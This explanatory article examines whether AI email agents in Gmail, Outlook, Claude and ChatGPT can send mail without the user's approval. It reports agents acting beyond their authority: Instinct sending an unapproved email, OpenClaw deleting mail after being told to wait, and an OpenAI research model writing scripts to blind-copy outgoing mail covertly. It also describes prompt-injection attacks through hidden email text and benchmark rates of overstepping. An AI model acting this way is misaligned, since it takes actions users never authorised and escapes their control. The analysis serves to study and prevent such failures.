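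The tool list changed within days of the server's general release on 24 November. On 26 November, Smith (2026) reported in *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers* that the server could not send, reply to or forward messages, or change a draft after creating it. Google had such tools, but only for partners. A day later, Kowalski (2026) reported in *Google documents seven new Gmail MCP operations* that Google's documentation now covered sending, replying and forwarding. Google's current guide lists 30 tools, including those three and one that updates drafts, and adds gmail.modify to the scopes that developers should request.

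Claude's Gmail connector had been able to send since August, and according to the software vendor Powerdrill, Claude's directory labels it "Made by Google". So a Google-made connector could send in Claude about three months before Google's public documentation listed a send tool. Partner access would explain the gap. Anthropic's tool list and Google's guide now both include sending, but they still differ in places. For example, only Anthropic lists a tool for deleting labels.

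Anthropic warns in its directory that it does not control which tools developers offer and cannot verify that the tools won't change. Someone who connected an app in the summer because it could only draft had probably already granted the gmail.compose permission. That permission also covers sending, so adding a send tool did not by itself require the user to consent again.

The server's tool list will matter more from 1 February 2027, when new terms that Smith quotes will require any tool that an AI agent drives to reach Gmail through Google's MCP servers. Developers who comply will have to send through a server that can hold each email for the user's approval. Google also provides a second address for apps that can't display its approval forms. This address offers only the tools that work without the forms. Since Google says sending needs approval, this shorter list is probably the nearest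 thing to a draft-only Gmail server. The new terms bind developers by contract, but they don't change the scopes.

Since July, Google has let Cloud customers control access to individual MCP tools by name. If Google extends this control to the Gmail server, an organisation's administrators could block send_message and leave create_draft available.

#### ChatGPT's Outlook app

ChatGPT's Outlook Email app can be prevented from sending mail through either its access token's permissions or ChatGPT's settings. OpenAI's *Outlook Email and Calendar apps in ChatGPT* lists 14 permissions, including Mail.ReadWrite and Mail.Send. A token with all of them can draft and send, but an administrator of the organisation's ChatGPT workspace has to enable the matching actions in ChatGPT separately.

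An organisation that wants ChatGPT only to draft could approve the Mail.Send permission and leave the send actions off. The limit would then depend on a setting that the workspace's administrator can change, and on OpenAI's software enforcing it. If the organisation instead withheld Mail.Send and Mail.Send.Shared, the equivalent permission for shared mailboxes, Microsoft would refuse to send an email for ChatGPT whatever the setting. OpenAI supports this choice and tells administrators to keep disabled every action that depends on a missing permission.

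The administrator has to make that choice in ChatGPT, because the Microsoft confirmation screen that follows offers only Accept or Cancel for the whole request. Some permissions also cover actions that OpenAI labels "Upcoming", so an administrator can approve access now for something ChatGPT cannot yet do. Reading the list carefully therefore matters more than testing what the app currently does.

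Even without Mail.Send, the app could cause mail to leave the account. It also requests MailboxSettings.ReadWrite, and Outlook's mailbox settings include inbox rules, which can forward incoming mail automatically. An organisation that wants a strict limit would also need to withhold MailboxSettings.ReadWrite.

#### Limits in the settings alone

Gmail doesn't separate permission to draft from permission to send, but some products let users do so in their settings. Claude users can disable individual tools, so they could turn off the ones that send and keep create_draft. Anthropic says that Spark, a mail app with a connector in Claude's directory, makes users enable send access separately from write access, which covers drafting. This choice is much like the one an Outlook administrator has, but a fault in Spark's software could bypass its setting, while Microsoft's check holds even if a third-party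 app is faulty.

### The same assistant on Gmail and Outlook

A vendor could build the consultant's drafting assistant for both Gmail and Outlook and request the narrowest access that lets it read mail and save drafts. The Gmail version would request gmail.readonly and gmail.compose, and the Outlook version would request Mail.ReadWrite. Either version could read the client's email, find the spring quotation and save a reply confirming £4,800, and the consultant would notice no difference in normal use.

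The difference appears when something goes wrong:

| What the agent tries to do | Gmail version | Outlook version |
|---|---|---|
| Send a saved draft or a new email | Succeeds | Microsoft refuses |
| Add a recipient to a draft | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Delete an email the client sent | Gmail refuses | Succeeds |
| Rewrite an email already sent or received | Gmail has no method for this | Succeeds until Microsoft enforces the December rule |

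If a bug makes the assistant send the reply instead of saving it, the client gets the old price in the Gmail version. In the Outlook version, the request fails and the draft stays where it was, so the consultant can still correct the figure.

An attacker could also mislead the agent, for example by emailing the consultant hidden text that tells any AI reader to send the latest contract to an outside address. If the model follows that instruction, the Gmail version can send the email immediately, but the Outlook version can only leave it in the drafts folder, where a message to a stranger should look odd.

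A cleverer attack would have the agent add the outside address to the blind-copy field of the ordinary reply to the client. The consultant might check the date and price, overlook the extra recipient and press send. Microsoft would accept the request because it comes from the consultant's own mail program. The permission keeps the agent from sending the email itself, but the attacker still gets a copy if the consultant sends it without noticing the extra address.

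The Outlook version can do more damage inside the mailbox, since it can delete the September thread that holds the right price. The consultant may be able to recover that thread or ask the colleague for a copy, but can't recall an email that has reached the client or an attacker. Microsoft's separation of drafting from sending is therefore better suited to preventing unintended sends, even though its drafting permission is broader.

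Calendar access could undo much of that protection. If the Outlook version can also write to the consultant's calendar, it can create an event for Tuesday at three and add the client as an attendee. Outlook then emails the client an invitation, and the event's description could include the old price. Spark's connector requires send access for managing calendar events, as it does for sending drafts. The consultant's assistant only needs to find a free slot, so Calendars.Read, Microsoft's permission for reading a calendar, is enough.

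## Approving each message or allowing an agent to send on its own

If an account's permissions let an agent send messages, the assistant's own settings determine whether the user sees a message before it goes out. Every Gmail scope for managing drafts also allows sending. The agent may have to ask the user to approve each message, or the user may once give it standing permission to send without asking.

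A draft is easier to change than a message shown in an approval prompt. If a draft says £4,800 and should say £5,200, a consultant can correct the figure directly. At a prompt, the consultant may have to refuse, tell the agent what to change and then read a new version. An unanswered prompt can also hold up the rest of the agent's task, which puts some pressure on the user to approve.

The user may also see less at a prompt:

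| | Draft in the mailbox | Approval prompt | Standing permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients | In the address lines | Depends on the product | Only after sending |
| Earlier messages in the thread | In the same window or a click away | May require opening the mailbox | Only after sending |
| Attachments | Listed, and the user can open them | Depends on the product | Only after sending |
| Full text | Shown and editable | Sometimes behind a further click | Only after sending |

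Microsoft's Cowork shows a preview of the email, but Graham Barlow had to open Details to read the one ChatGPT was about to send. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in released products are a single line containing a raw command, and some ask only "Allow this action?", so a user can approve an email without seeing it.

### Claude's new default

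Claude used to ask by default before sending an email. In an October update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic announced that Auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, Claude acts without asking unless an automated check of its actions flags a risk. If the consultant has one of these plans and has never chosen a mode, Claude may now respond to "reply to Anna" by sending a reply the consultant hasn't seen.

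The outcome depends on both the mode and the permission set for each tool. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, a guide to its agent for longer tasks (unrelated to Microsoft's Cowork), explains how they combine. For a tool that sends email, the result is:

| Tool's permission | Manual mode | Auto mode | Skip mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs approval | Asks | Sends unless the check flags it | Sends |
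| Always allow | Sends | Sends, normally without the check | Sends |
| Always ask | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Blocked | Cannot send | Cannot send | Cannot send |

Tools that write or delete are initially set to "Needs approval", as Engadget reported before the default changed. That label is misleading in Auto mode, where most such actions don't need the user's approval. Choosing "Always allow" also removes the automated check, except for tools that the connector marks as destructive, such as one that deletes data. A user in Auto mode who chooses "Always allow" for sending messages therefore has less protection than one who keeps "Needs approval".

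The "Always ask" permission, which Anthropic is introducing gradually, comes closest to letting a user approve every email. It applies to one tool at a time, and Claude has separate tools for sending, replying and forwarding, so the user would need to set it for all three. Choosing "Always allow" later, even from a phone, overrides it. A scheduled task that needs approval may wait for an answer or finish without sending anything.

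Anthropic warns that the automated check can miss risky actions. It advises users to review what Claude does, or consider returning to Manual mode, for work with real consequences, such as "messages sent as you". This is sensible advice for an inbox agent, but under the new default users have to find and follow it themselves.

The check also probably wouldn't catch the consultant's problem. Anthropic gives data theft and prompt injection as examples of what the check looks for, and a reply that confirms an old price to the client who asked about it involves neither.

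### ChatGPT's four options

ChatGPT has no direct equivalent of Claude's modes. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes up to four options for each connected app:

- "Always ask" requires approval for reading as well as for making changes.
- "Allow read actions" lets ChatGPT read freely but requires approval for changes.
- "Allow low-risk actions" approves low-risk actions automatically. ChatGPT may ask about riskier ones or refuse them.
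- "Allow all actions" lets ChatGPT carry out supported actions without further prompts.

The third option applies unless another setting overrides it. OpenAI lists sending an email among the actions that may need additional review, so a ChatGPT user who hasn't changed the settings will probably be asked for approval before an email is sent. A Claude user on a plan with the new default probably won't be asked.

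The "Allow all actions" option effectively lets an agent send messages without asking each time. OpenAI leaves it out of the standard account-wide menu, though it may be available for an individual app or account. An approval card can also include an "Always allow" button, but not for people in managed workspaces or for actions that need additional safety review, so users may never see that button on an email.

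### What administrators can override

An organisation's administrator can set limits that members can't loosen. The owner of an Anthropic Team or Enterprise account can let Claude search and summarise email but not send it, and this restriction applies to everyone who uses the connector. Claude's Outlook tools for sending, which arrived in July, also need consent from a Microsoft administrator before anyone can use them, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*.

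Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* explains that owners can also remove Auto mode or stop new tasks from starting in it. Another setting lets members give lasting approval to tools that make changes. It is off by default, so members approve these tools for each task. Under that default, a task that answers ten emails might need only one approval, rather than one for each message.

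ChatGPT administrators control who can use an app, which actions it can take and when it needs the user's approval. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes a "Disable new actions" policy, which stops an app from gaining abilities unnoticed but does not turn off send actions that are already enabled. The approval settings apply only to ordinary conversations, and whoever builds a workspace agent decides when it needs approval.

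### The case for standing permission

Many emails are so routine that a person adds nothing by approving them. If a colleague asks whether Tuesday at three still works and the calendar shows that it does, the consultant will approve "Yes, see you then" every time. *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes the same problem with ChatGPT's updates to a project list in Notion, a note-taking app. The user always approves these updates and asks for a way to allow that specific action permanently or for 30 minutes.

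Whether a prompt is worth the interruption depends on how often it helps the user catch an error and how serious that error is. Suppose that a prompt takes ten seconds to answer, one reply in 200 contains an error, and the user catches half of the errors. The user then spends about 67 minutes answering 400 prompts for each error caught. That is too long to spend avoiding a mix-up about a meeting, which a second email can fix, but it is worthwhile if the error is a £400 mistake in a price.

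The agent has to classify an email before it can decide whether to ask the user for approval, and this is difficult. The client's message to the consultant was mostly about moving a meeting, so anyone sorting mail by subject would have called it routine, but it also contained a costly half-sentence about the price.

Approval prompts also cause delay. ChatGPT can run a task whenever a new Gmail message arrives, but if an action needs approval, the task pauses until the user reviews it, according to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*. A customer who writes at nine in the evening might wait until morning for a reply that was ready within a minute. For most email, an overnight wait does little harm, and an automatic acknowledgement would cover many of the exceptions. The argument for sending without approval is stronger for chat and for jobs such as booking appointments, where somebody else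 may take the slot.

A third argument is that people approve prompts out of habit, so removing the prompts loses little. Most of the evidence on this comes from coding.

### How carefully people answer prompts

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, approve 97% of its permission prompts. That alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the commands were probably safe. In a more direct test, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

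Auto mode's check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers had refused only six of the commands it allowed, so also requiring human approval would have raised the number blocked to 943.

Many programmers also skip permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the prompts bypassed, and 62% of users have at some point bypassed them or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The practitioners' study *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep working rather than from growing trust.

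Anthropic was testing a feature it wanted to make the default, and the testers worked in a made-up environment where a bad command had no consequences for them. Commands are also harder to judge than emails. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Some of them may want a different approach, but the figure suggests that people read and object when shown prose about something they care about. An approval prompt that displays a whole email may be more like a plan than a command.

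*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people without a software background on everyday tasks. Each participant supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group decided whether to approve each action, another relied on an automated reviewer, and a third set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

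Participants who set rules blocked about 40% of the overreaching actions, the lowest share of any group. This was 20 percentage points less than those who approved everything and 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer. Their rules seldom let these actions through directly, because 114 of the 140 rules were set to "ask". Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through, participants approved 133 at a prompt, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

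Setting rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but people answered the remaining prompts less well. Fewer prompts evidently don't guarantee that people pay more attention to each one. Perhaps people assumed that the system was applying the preferences they had already stated.

When they had to approve each action, Yan's participants blocked roughly 60% of the overreach, a much larger share than Anthropic's testers did. The actions were easier to understand, and seven of the 18 were bad, which gave participants good reason to stay alert. In a real mailbox, where perhaps one reply in 200 is wrong, users' attention would probably fade. Yan's automated reviewer blocked only about 54% of the overreach, so Anthropic's 89% for dangerous commands may not hold for everyday actions such as sending email.

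The design of approval requests also matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) summarises older research in which few people paid attention to the permissions an app requested at installation, and people accepted consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate. But it also cites a 2013 study by Akhawe and Felt showing that how well security warnings work depends strongly on their design. The evidence that people approve requests out of habit is therefore a good argument for asking less often and showing more each time, but a weaker argument for never asking.

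### The case against standing permission

An agent with standing permission to send email can send a message that the user cannot take back. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that most agents at the time ran a task from start to finish and left the user to inspect the result. That is reasonable for a spreadsheet, but a client may read an email before the user has inspected it.

The ability to correct mistakes supports giving an agent standing permission to send some messages, but not all. Defenders of standing permission can fairly argue that an email approved by hand is just as hard to recall, and that a quick correction repairs most mistakes, such as a wrong meeting time. But a correction doesn't make a recipient forget a confidential fact, and it may not release the sender from a price quoted in the email.

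The message also goes out under the user's name. In TechRadar's *I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply*, one user worries about Claude "exposing my cost or another client's IP", and adds that an apology from Claude won't bring a client back. People have long accepted out-of-office replies that the sender never reads, but they recognise those as automatic. A line saying that an assistant sent the message would make recipients more accepting of an agent's emails, but the emails would seem less personal than the user wanted.

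The most serious objection to a general permission is that it leaves out context on which the risk depends. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) points out that choosing "Always Allow" for a tool that emails attachments covers every later recipient and file. A user might choose it while sending a brochure to a customer, and the agent could then send a confidential file to a stranger under the same permission.

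ConLeash offers narrower permissions, such as which files the agent may attach and who may receive them, and asks again if a later email falls outside those limits. In 50 real agent sessions, it detected 278 of 291 such cases. In a study, 16 people granted these limited permissions 3.5 times as often as they granted unlimited ones in the comparison system. Narrower permissions may therefore lead people to let agents do more unattended, which is safe only if the limits are well chosen.

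### One narrow rule and three messages

Suppose the consultant adopts a cautious rule: the agent may send without asking only to colleagues, and only to confirm times.

In the first message, a colleague asks whether Tuesday at three still works. The agent checks the calendar and replies, "Yes, see you then." The rule works well here because a mistake would do little harm. If the calendar is out of date, somebody waits ten minutes in a meeting room.

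The second comes from a colleague in sales, who asks, "Can you confirm Friday for the proposal?" The recipient is a colleague and the answer is a day, so "Confirmed for Friday" fits the rule. But it also commits the consultant to two days' work, and the colleague may pass that commitment on to the client within minutes. The agent can see from the calendar that Friday is free, but not whether the proposal will be finished. The consultant could narrow the rule to meetings already in the calendar, so that the agent would have to ask before sending a reply like this.

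The third message reveals something that the recipient wasn't supposed to know. A colleague writes, "Are you still meeting Priya and HR at two on Friday?" Priya's job is at risk, and the colleague has only guessed that there is a meeting. The agent finds it in the calendar and answers, "Yes, two on Friday is still on." This message looks the most harmless because it goes to a colleague, contains no sensitive word and only confirms the time of a meeting.

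An attentive consultant would probably have caught this at an approval prompt, because the consultant knows who has been told about Priya. An agent might catch it if somebody has marked the calendar entry as private. *Capable but Careless* (2026) includes a prompt that makes an agent work out who will read a message, which norms apply to those readers and which facts are fit to share with them. That would help with a reply that mentions a medical appointment, but less so when nothing in the mailbox shows that the meeting itself is a secret.

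The two halves of the rule also differ in how firmly software can enforce them. A program outside the model can compare each address with a list of colleagues and block messages to anyone else, though a group address could include an outsider. The "only to confirm times" half depends on what a message means, so a model would normally have to judge it. A vendor could avoid that by limiting automatic replies to a fixed sentence with a blank for the time, though even that would have given Priya's meeting away. Outlook similarly limits its automatic answers to accepting or declining.

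Claude's four tool permissions can't express either half of this rule because each applies to a whole tool, such as replying, regardless of who receives the email or what it contains. A user who wants this rule would have to write it as an instruction, which nothing would enforce.

### Sending after a delay

As a compromise, the agent can write the reply, notify the user and send it after a delay, such as an hour, unless the user cancels. Routine mail still goes out without a click, and the user has time to stop a mistake. Neither Claude's three modes nor ChatGPT's four options include such a delay, and Gmail's Undo lasts at most 30 seconds, which is too short.

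A delay protects the user only if they look in time and notice the problem. If the consultant sees 80% of the notices within the hour and spots half of the errors in those messages, they catch 40% of errors. Reading equally well, they would catch 50% if the agent always waited for approval, and none if it sent messages immediately. The delay helps little on a day of back-to-back meetings, when the consultant's failure to object means only that they are busy. The agent could count only the time when the consultant is active in the mailbox, or leave the message as a draft.

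The notice should show the recipients and the full text. Otherwise, people may learn to swipe it away as quickly as they would a poor prompt. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether the user can undo an action, with stronger warnings or an extra confirmation when they can't. A delayed email can be undone only until the hour is up, so the notice would also need to show the time remaining.

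The delay should run outside the agent's control, since a model misled by a hidden instruction could otherwise skip it. On Outlook, a vendor could give the agent a token that only allows drafting, and keep the permission to send in a separate program that waits an hour and starts the wait again if the draft changes. On Gmail, a token that lets the agent draft would also let it send immediately, so the delay would work only if the vendor's software kept the agent from accessing the token.

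## Messages sent that the user did not intend

An unintended send is a message that the user had not authorised, or one that differs from what the user meant in its recipients, thread or content. It can happen in three ways, and a draft protects the user against them to different degrees:

| What went wrong | Example from the consultant's mailbox | If the agent could only save drafts |
|---|---|---|
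| The agent had no authority to send | Asked to summarise the client's email, it also answers it | The reply stays in the drafts folder |
| The agent was supposed to ask first and did not | Told to check before every send, it confirms Tuesday by itself | The reply stays in the drafts folder |
| The agent was told to send but got the message wrong | Told to reply to the client, it copies in her colleague | The consultant has to notice the extra name |

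If the tool cannot send messages, the failures in the first two rows cannot happen, even if the user reads nothing. But an error in the message itself goes out if the user presses send without noticing it.

The public record of such messages consists mostly of users' posts, which news sites repeat. It includes a case of each type, but the evidence varies a lot from case to case.

### The alleged email to the FBI

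The most widely seen case has the weakest evidence. On 20 September 2026, Katie Miller posted screenshots of a Reddit discussion on X and wrote that a user was "freaking out" because ChatGPT had emailed the FBI without being prompted. Her post drew more than 8.2 million views, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Emailed FBI From Connected Gmail, Vows 'No More' Unauthorised Actions* (2026). In the screenshots, ChatGPT appears to say that it searched the user's connected Gmail account and sent the email. Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (2026) also presented the story as a user's claim, and IBTimes UK found no independent evidence that the email was sent.

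If the story is true as told, the agent had no authority to send anything. But the main evidence is ChatGPT's own account of what it did, which may be wrong. A reply in *ChatGPT Gmail integration snafu*, a thread on the MalwareTips forum, points out that a model with access to tools can misread a search result or make up details of a message that doesn't exist. It recommends checking Gmail's sent folder and the Google account's activity instead of relying on the model's account. A model may also apologise for something it never did if the user accuses it firmly enough. ChatGPT's promise of "no more" unauthorised actions is a weak safeguard because it doesn't change the app's permissions or approval settings.

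Finding the email in the sent folder would not explain how it came to be sent. ChatGPT normally asks before it sends an email, so the user may have pressed Allow without opening the details, or may earlier have let the app carry out all actions without asking. Otherwise, ChatGPT's approval step failed. That would be much more serious than a hasty click, because it could also affect users who had done nothing careless. Screenshots of the chat can't show which explanation is correct.

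### The email Instinct sent without asking

The Instinct case is better supported, because a named person described her own experience. Instinct is an invite-only assistant from the startup Spear Street Technology that users give tasks by text message or WhatsApp. In August 2026 Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, wrote that it had "sent an innocuous email on my behalf without checking with me first". *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (The AI Downside, 2026) reports that she then disconnected her email. The company later told the Wall Street Journal that it was taking testers' concerns seriously, which doesn't explain why Instinct sent the email.

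Stanton evidently expected Instinct to check with her. It is less clear whether she had been promised that it would, or had told it to. Sending is part of what such agents are for. Bhatia (2026), in *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, attributes the appeal of agents like Instinct to their ability to find the relevant information, write an email and send it, where a chatbot would only draft it. Someone who asks an agent to arrange a dinner has arguably authorised the emails needed to arrange it. The user may think the request covers only the planning, while the agent treats it as covering everything up to the confirmation.

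Stanton would probably have approved this email if Instinct had shown it to her, so a draft would not have improved the text. But she lost her reason to rely on the assistant. "One unauthorized action can reset that trust to zero," she wrote. Her reaction makes sense even though the email was harmless. Until then, she could assume that nothing would be sent without her knowledge. Afterwards, she had to allow for the possibility that the assistant might send any message without her knowledge, including one that mattered, and she could not estimate how often that would happen.

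Disconnecting the account should stop the assistant from sending more messages, but it doesn't delete data the assistant has already copied. Another tester, Claire Vo, received an inbox summary from Instinct hours after she cut off its access to her Google account. According to the assistant, it had stored her emails in plain text so it could search them later.

### Three lawyers on one thread

In July 2026 Xiao Ma, a ChatGPT user, described a case in which the agent did have permission to write to the recipients. Ma wanted to send separate requests to three lawyers, but ChatGPT put all three on one thread.

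Emailing three lawyers together by mistake can do harm even if the text is correct. Each lawyer learns that the sender is approaching the other two, which may affect what they quote or whether they reply. If the email describes a dispute, all three now have the details and one another's names.

Whether the send was unauthorised depends on what Ma had asked for. "Email these three lawyers and ask what they would charge" can mean one email to all three or a separate email to each. If the instruction was that ambiguous, the request was badly specified, and ChatGPT had authority to write to all three but acted on the wrong reading. If Ma had said "separately", ChatGPT sent an email that Ma had ruled out.

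The user isn't solely to blame, even when the instruction is loose. A human assistant would know that people usually approach competing professionals one at a time. Even an assistant who didn't know this could see that separate emails are safer, because the sender can bring the lawyers together later but can't undo a shared thread. An agent that finds two readings of a request should ask which one the user meant, or at least choose the one that is easier to correct.

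A draft would have given Ma a good chance of catching this. Three names in the address line are easy to see, and Ma knew there should be only one. An outdated price like the consultant's is much harder to spot. An approval prompt would have worked as well only if it showed the recipients without a further click.

### When the instruction to wait disappears

Telling an agent to wait for approval does not guarantee that it will. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her email account. She asked it to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting emails. Yue told it to stop, but could not halt it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026).

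The likely cause was the size of her inbox. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context. When a task exceeds that limit, the software around the model typically replaces the older text with a summary. Yue's instruction came at the beginning, before a great deal of mail, and the software seems to have dropped it when summarizing. The agent would then have continued the task of archiving and deleting mail without the instruction to wait.

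Afterwards Yue asked whether the agent remembered being told not to act without her approval, and it answered, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it". Her question had just repeated the rule, so the answer doesn't show that the rule was in the agent's context while it was deleting, and doesn't contradict the explanation. An agent's account of its own behaviour is poor evidence, as with the supposed confession about the FBI.

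Yue called it a "rookie mistake", though she had taken the sensible precaution of running the same process on a test inbox, where it worked for weeks without trouble. The test inbox was much smaller, so the software may never have had to condense anything. Users who learn from experience when to trust an agent can be misled in the same way if the agent makes mistakes only when the mailbox is large or the task is long.

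The same fault could cause an agent to send an email when the user told it to "draft a reply and wait". Only a limit outside the model, such as an access token without permission to send, would reliably prevent this.

OpenAI has published a case in which summarising a conversation led a model to invent a task. Schock (2026) reports in *OpenAI-Agent baute Skripte für heimliche Mail-Blindkopie* that, during training, an internal research model was supposed to write a document about health and fitness priorities. After the software summarised the conversation, the model began looking for a script about vehicle costs, which the user had never mentioned. When it found none, it wrote scripts that would blind-copy outgoing emails to an address the user had not requested. In its reasoning, it called the recipient an "attacker". It continued even after seeing the real task.

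OpenAI says the scripts never ran, no email went out and no customers were affected. So this is not an unintended send, but it does point to a gap in the protection that a draft offers, because a script could add a recipient to outgoing mail after the user has checked the address line and pressed send.

### Why nobody can count these incidents

For email, lists of AI incidents mostly repeat the same handful of anecdotes, sometimes less accurately. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news about AI incidents and summarises it with AI. OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026) says that Instinct sent "emails" without consent, while Stanton described one. SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns amid praise*, which draws on TechCrunch's reporting, also mentions only one user and one email.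 The monitor also says that Instinct kept accessing inboxes after users had revoked its access, but Vo's summary could equally have come from copies that Instinct had already stored.

Another entry, OECD's *ChatGPT Integration on Mac Sends iMessages Without User Consent* (2026), classes a supposed security flaw in ChatGPT's Apple Messages plugin as an incident. It conflicts with iClarified's *ChatGPT for Mac Adds Apple Messages Plugin* (2026), which reported at the launch a day earlier that the plugin prompts the user for approval before each send. The plugin could still have a flaw, but the entry gives no example of one and identifies no message that anyone received. By contrast, the day after Claude gained the ability to send email, OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Gains Autonomous Gmail Email Sending, Raising Potential Risks* (2026) stated that nobody had yet reported an actual incident.

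Counting reported incidents would measure press coverage more than failures. Most people who find a strange message in their sent folder don't post about it, and some never look there. Nobody outside the vendors knows how many emails agents send, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate from a count of incidents.

### AuthorizationBench

Researchers can avoid both problems by giving agents the same tasks in a controlled setting and recording everything they do. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this kind, AuthorizationBench, which measures whether an agent stays within what the user authorised, whether or not harm follows. The paper opens with an imagined user, Emily, who makes almost the same request as Yue. She asks an agent which emails she could archive or delete, and it archives and deletes some itself. It removes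 only promotional emails, so a test for damage would not detect a problem.

The researchers started from 44 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. They took these from social media, forums, news reports, legal and policy documents, and research. For each case they wrote down the user's instruction, what would count as completing the task, and which actions were not authorised. They then created 242 variants by changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent, making 286 tasks in all.

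In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum. In a recorded run, the agent used the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code, then gave the user the correct fix. The run counts as both a completed task and an unauthorised action.

The tasks ran in a simulated environment with made-up accounts and data. The agent could always finish the task properly, and nothing prevented it from taking the forbidden action. Another language model played the user and replied only when the agent asked something. A separate model judged each full run. A human reviewed 100 runs without seeing the model's verdicts and agreed with it on 97 about whether the agent had overstepped.

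One of the three disagreements concerned a message's content. Asked to send performance dates to a booking agent, the inbox agent also included the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. The human considered these additions more than the user had authorised, while the model classified them as useful context. Careful people could disagree about the same message, so some content errors will be hard to classify.

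Zhang and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on 286 tasks. They ran each model at low and high reasoning effort in three agent frameworks, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its context, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents took at least one unauthorised action in 19.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest rate, 10.5%, and GLM 5.3 had the highest, 26.6%, both at high effort in OpenAI's framework.

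The framework also made a difference. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in about 14% of runs in two of the frameworks and 18.9% in the third, so a model's rate in one product may not hold in another.

The researchers also compared runs under different conditions:

| Comparison | Share of runs with an unauthorised action | Could chance easily explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Low or high reasoning effort | 19.3% or 19.1% | Yes |
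| Agent consulted the user before finishing, or did not | 14.0% or 21.6% | No |
| Ordinary pressure or malicious text, in 87 matched pairs of tasks | 23.5% or 17.6% | No |
| Action directly harmful or not, in 91 matched pairs | 17.9% or 20.8% | Yes |

More reasoning hardly changed the overall rate, even though it gave agents more time to consider what the user wanted. In individual combinations of model and framework, the rate fell by as much as 5.9 percentage points or rose by as much as 5.6, but none of these changes was statistically reliable. Longer reasoning may help an agent work out how to carry out an action without making it more likely to ask whether it should take that action.

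Successful runs were no safer. Of the 6,327 runs in which the agent completed the task, 1,209 (19.1%) also contained an unauthorised action. A user who looks only at the result would miss these actions. In the consultant's case, a correct summary of the client's email would not show that the agent had also replied to it.

The agents in this test overstepped more often under ordinary pressures than when somebody had planted malicious text, such as instructions to the agent in an incoming email. Zhang and colleagues list 12 kinds of ordinary pressure, and two of them closely match the cases above. One is a phrase with two plausible readings, as Ma's request may have been. The other is so much material that the agent loses an early detail that set the limits of its task, which seems to have happened in Yue's inbox.

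The benchmark does not directly estimate how often agents send unauthorised email. It divides its main results into ten domains, such as office work and healthcare, with no separate figure for email. Office work covers email along with documents, meetings and personnel matters, and other domains include messages to friends, patients or lawyers. The unauthorised actions also range from posting in public to reading a private file. In one run, Gemini 3.8 Flash searched outside its workspace for a sales target and opened a private finance file, which broke the limits of its task without sending anything.

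#### Why 19.2% is not an everyday rate

Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one of them. That holds for tasks like those in the benchmark, but not for a normal day's email. The researchers chose the 44 original cases because an agent had overstepped in them, and every task contains some pressure to overstep again. In 118 of the 286 tasks, that pressure is malicious text, which most emails to the consultant don't contain.

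If one in 50 of the consultant's requests put an agent under similar pressure, and it acted without authorisation in 19.2% of those, 1,000 requests would produce about four unauthorised actions, plus any that happened without such pressure. The one in 50 is an assumption. Nobody has measured the real figure, and SmarterArticles notes that no census of agents' everyday work exists.

The simulated environment also lacked the protections that real products have. The researchers did not use access controls to block the forbidden actions, because they wanted to see whether the agents would hold back by themselves. In a real account, an agent's attempt to send an email might trigger an approval prompt, or the mail service might refuse the request.

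Some features of the test could make the rate too low instead. The judge looked only for actions that the researchers had listed in advance, so an agent that overstepped in an unexpected way would have passed. Runs lasted about five minutes and at most 35 steps, so they would miss a failure like that of Yue's agent, which behaved well for weeks before it failed.

The benchmark is more useful for comparing agents under the same conditions. It also gives good reason to doubt that a capable agent will stay within the limits of a plain-language instruction just because it understands the task.

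#### Does asking keep an agent in bounds?

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. Asking may not have caused the difference, so these figures don't establish that approval prompts reduce overstepping.

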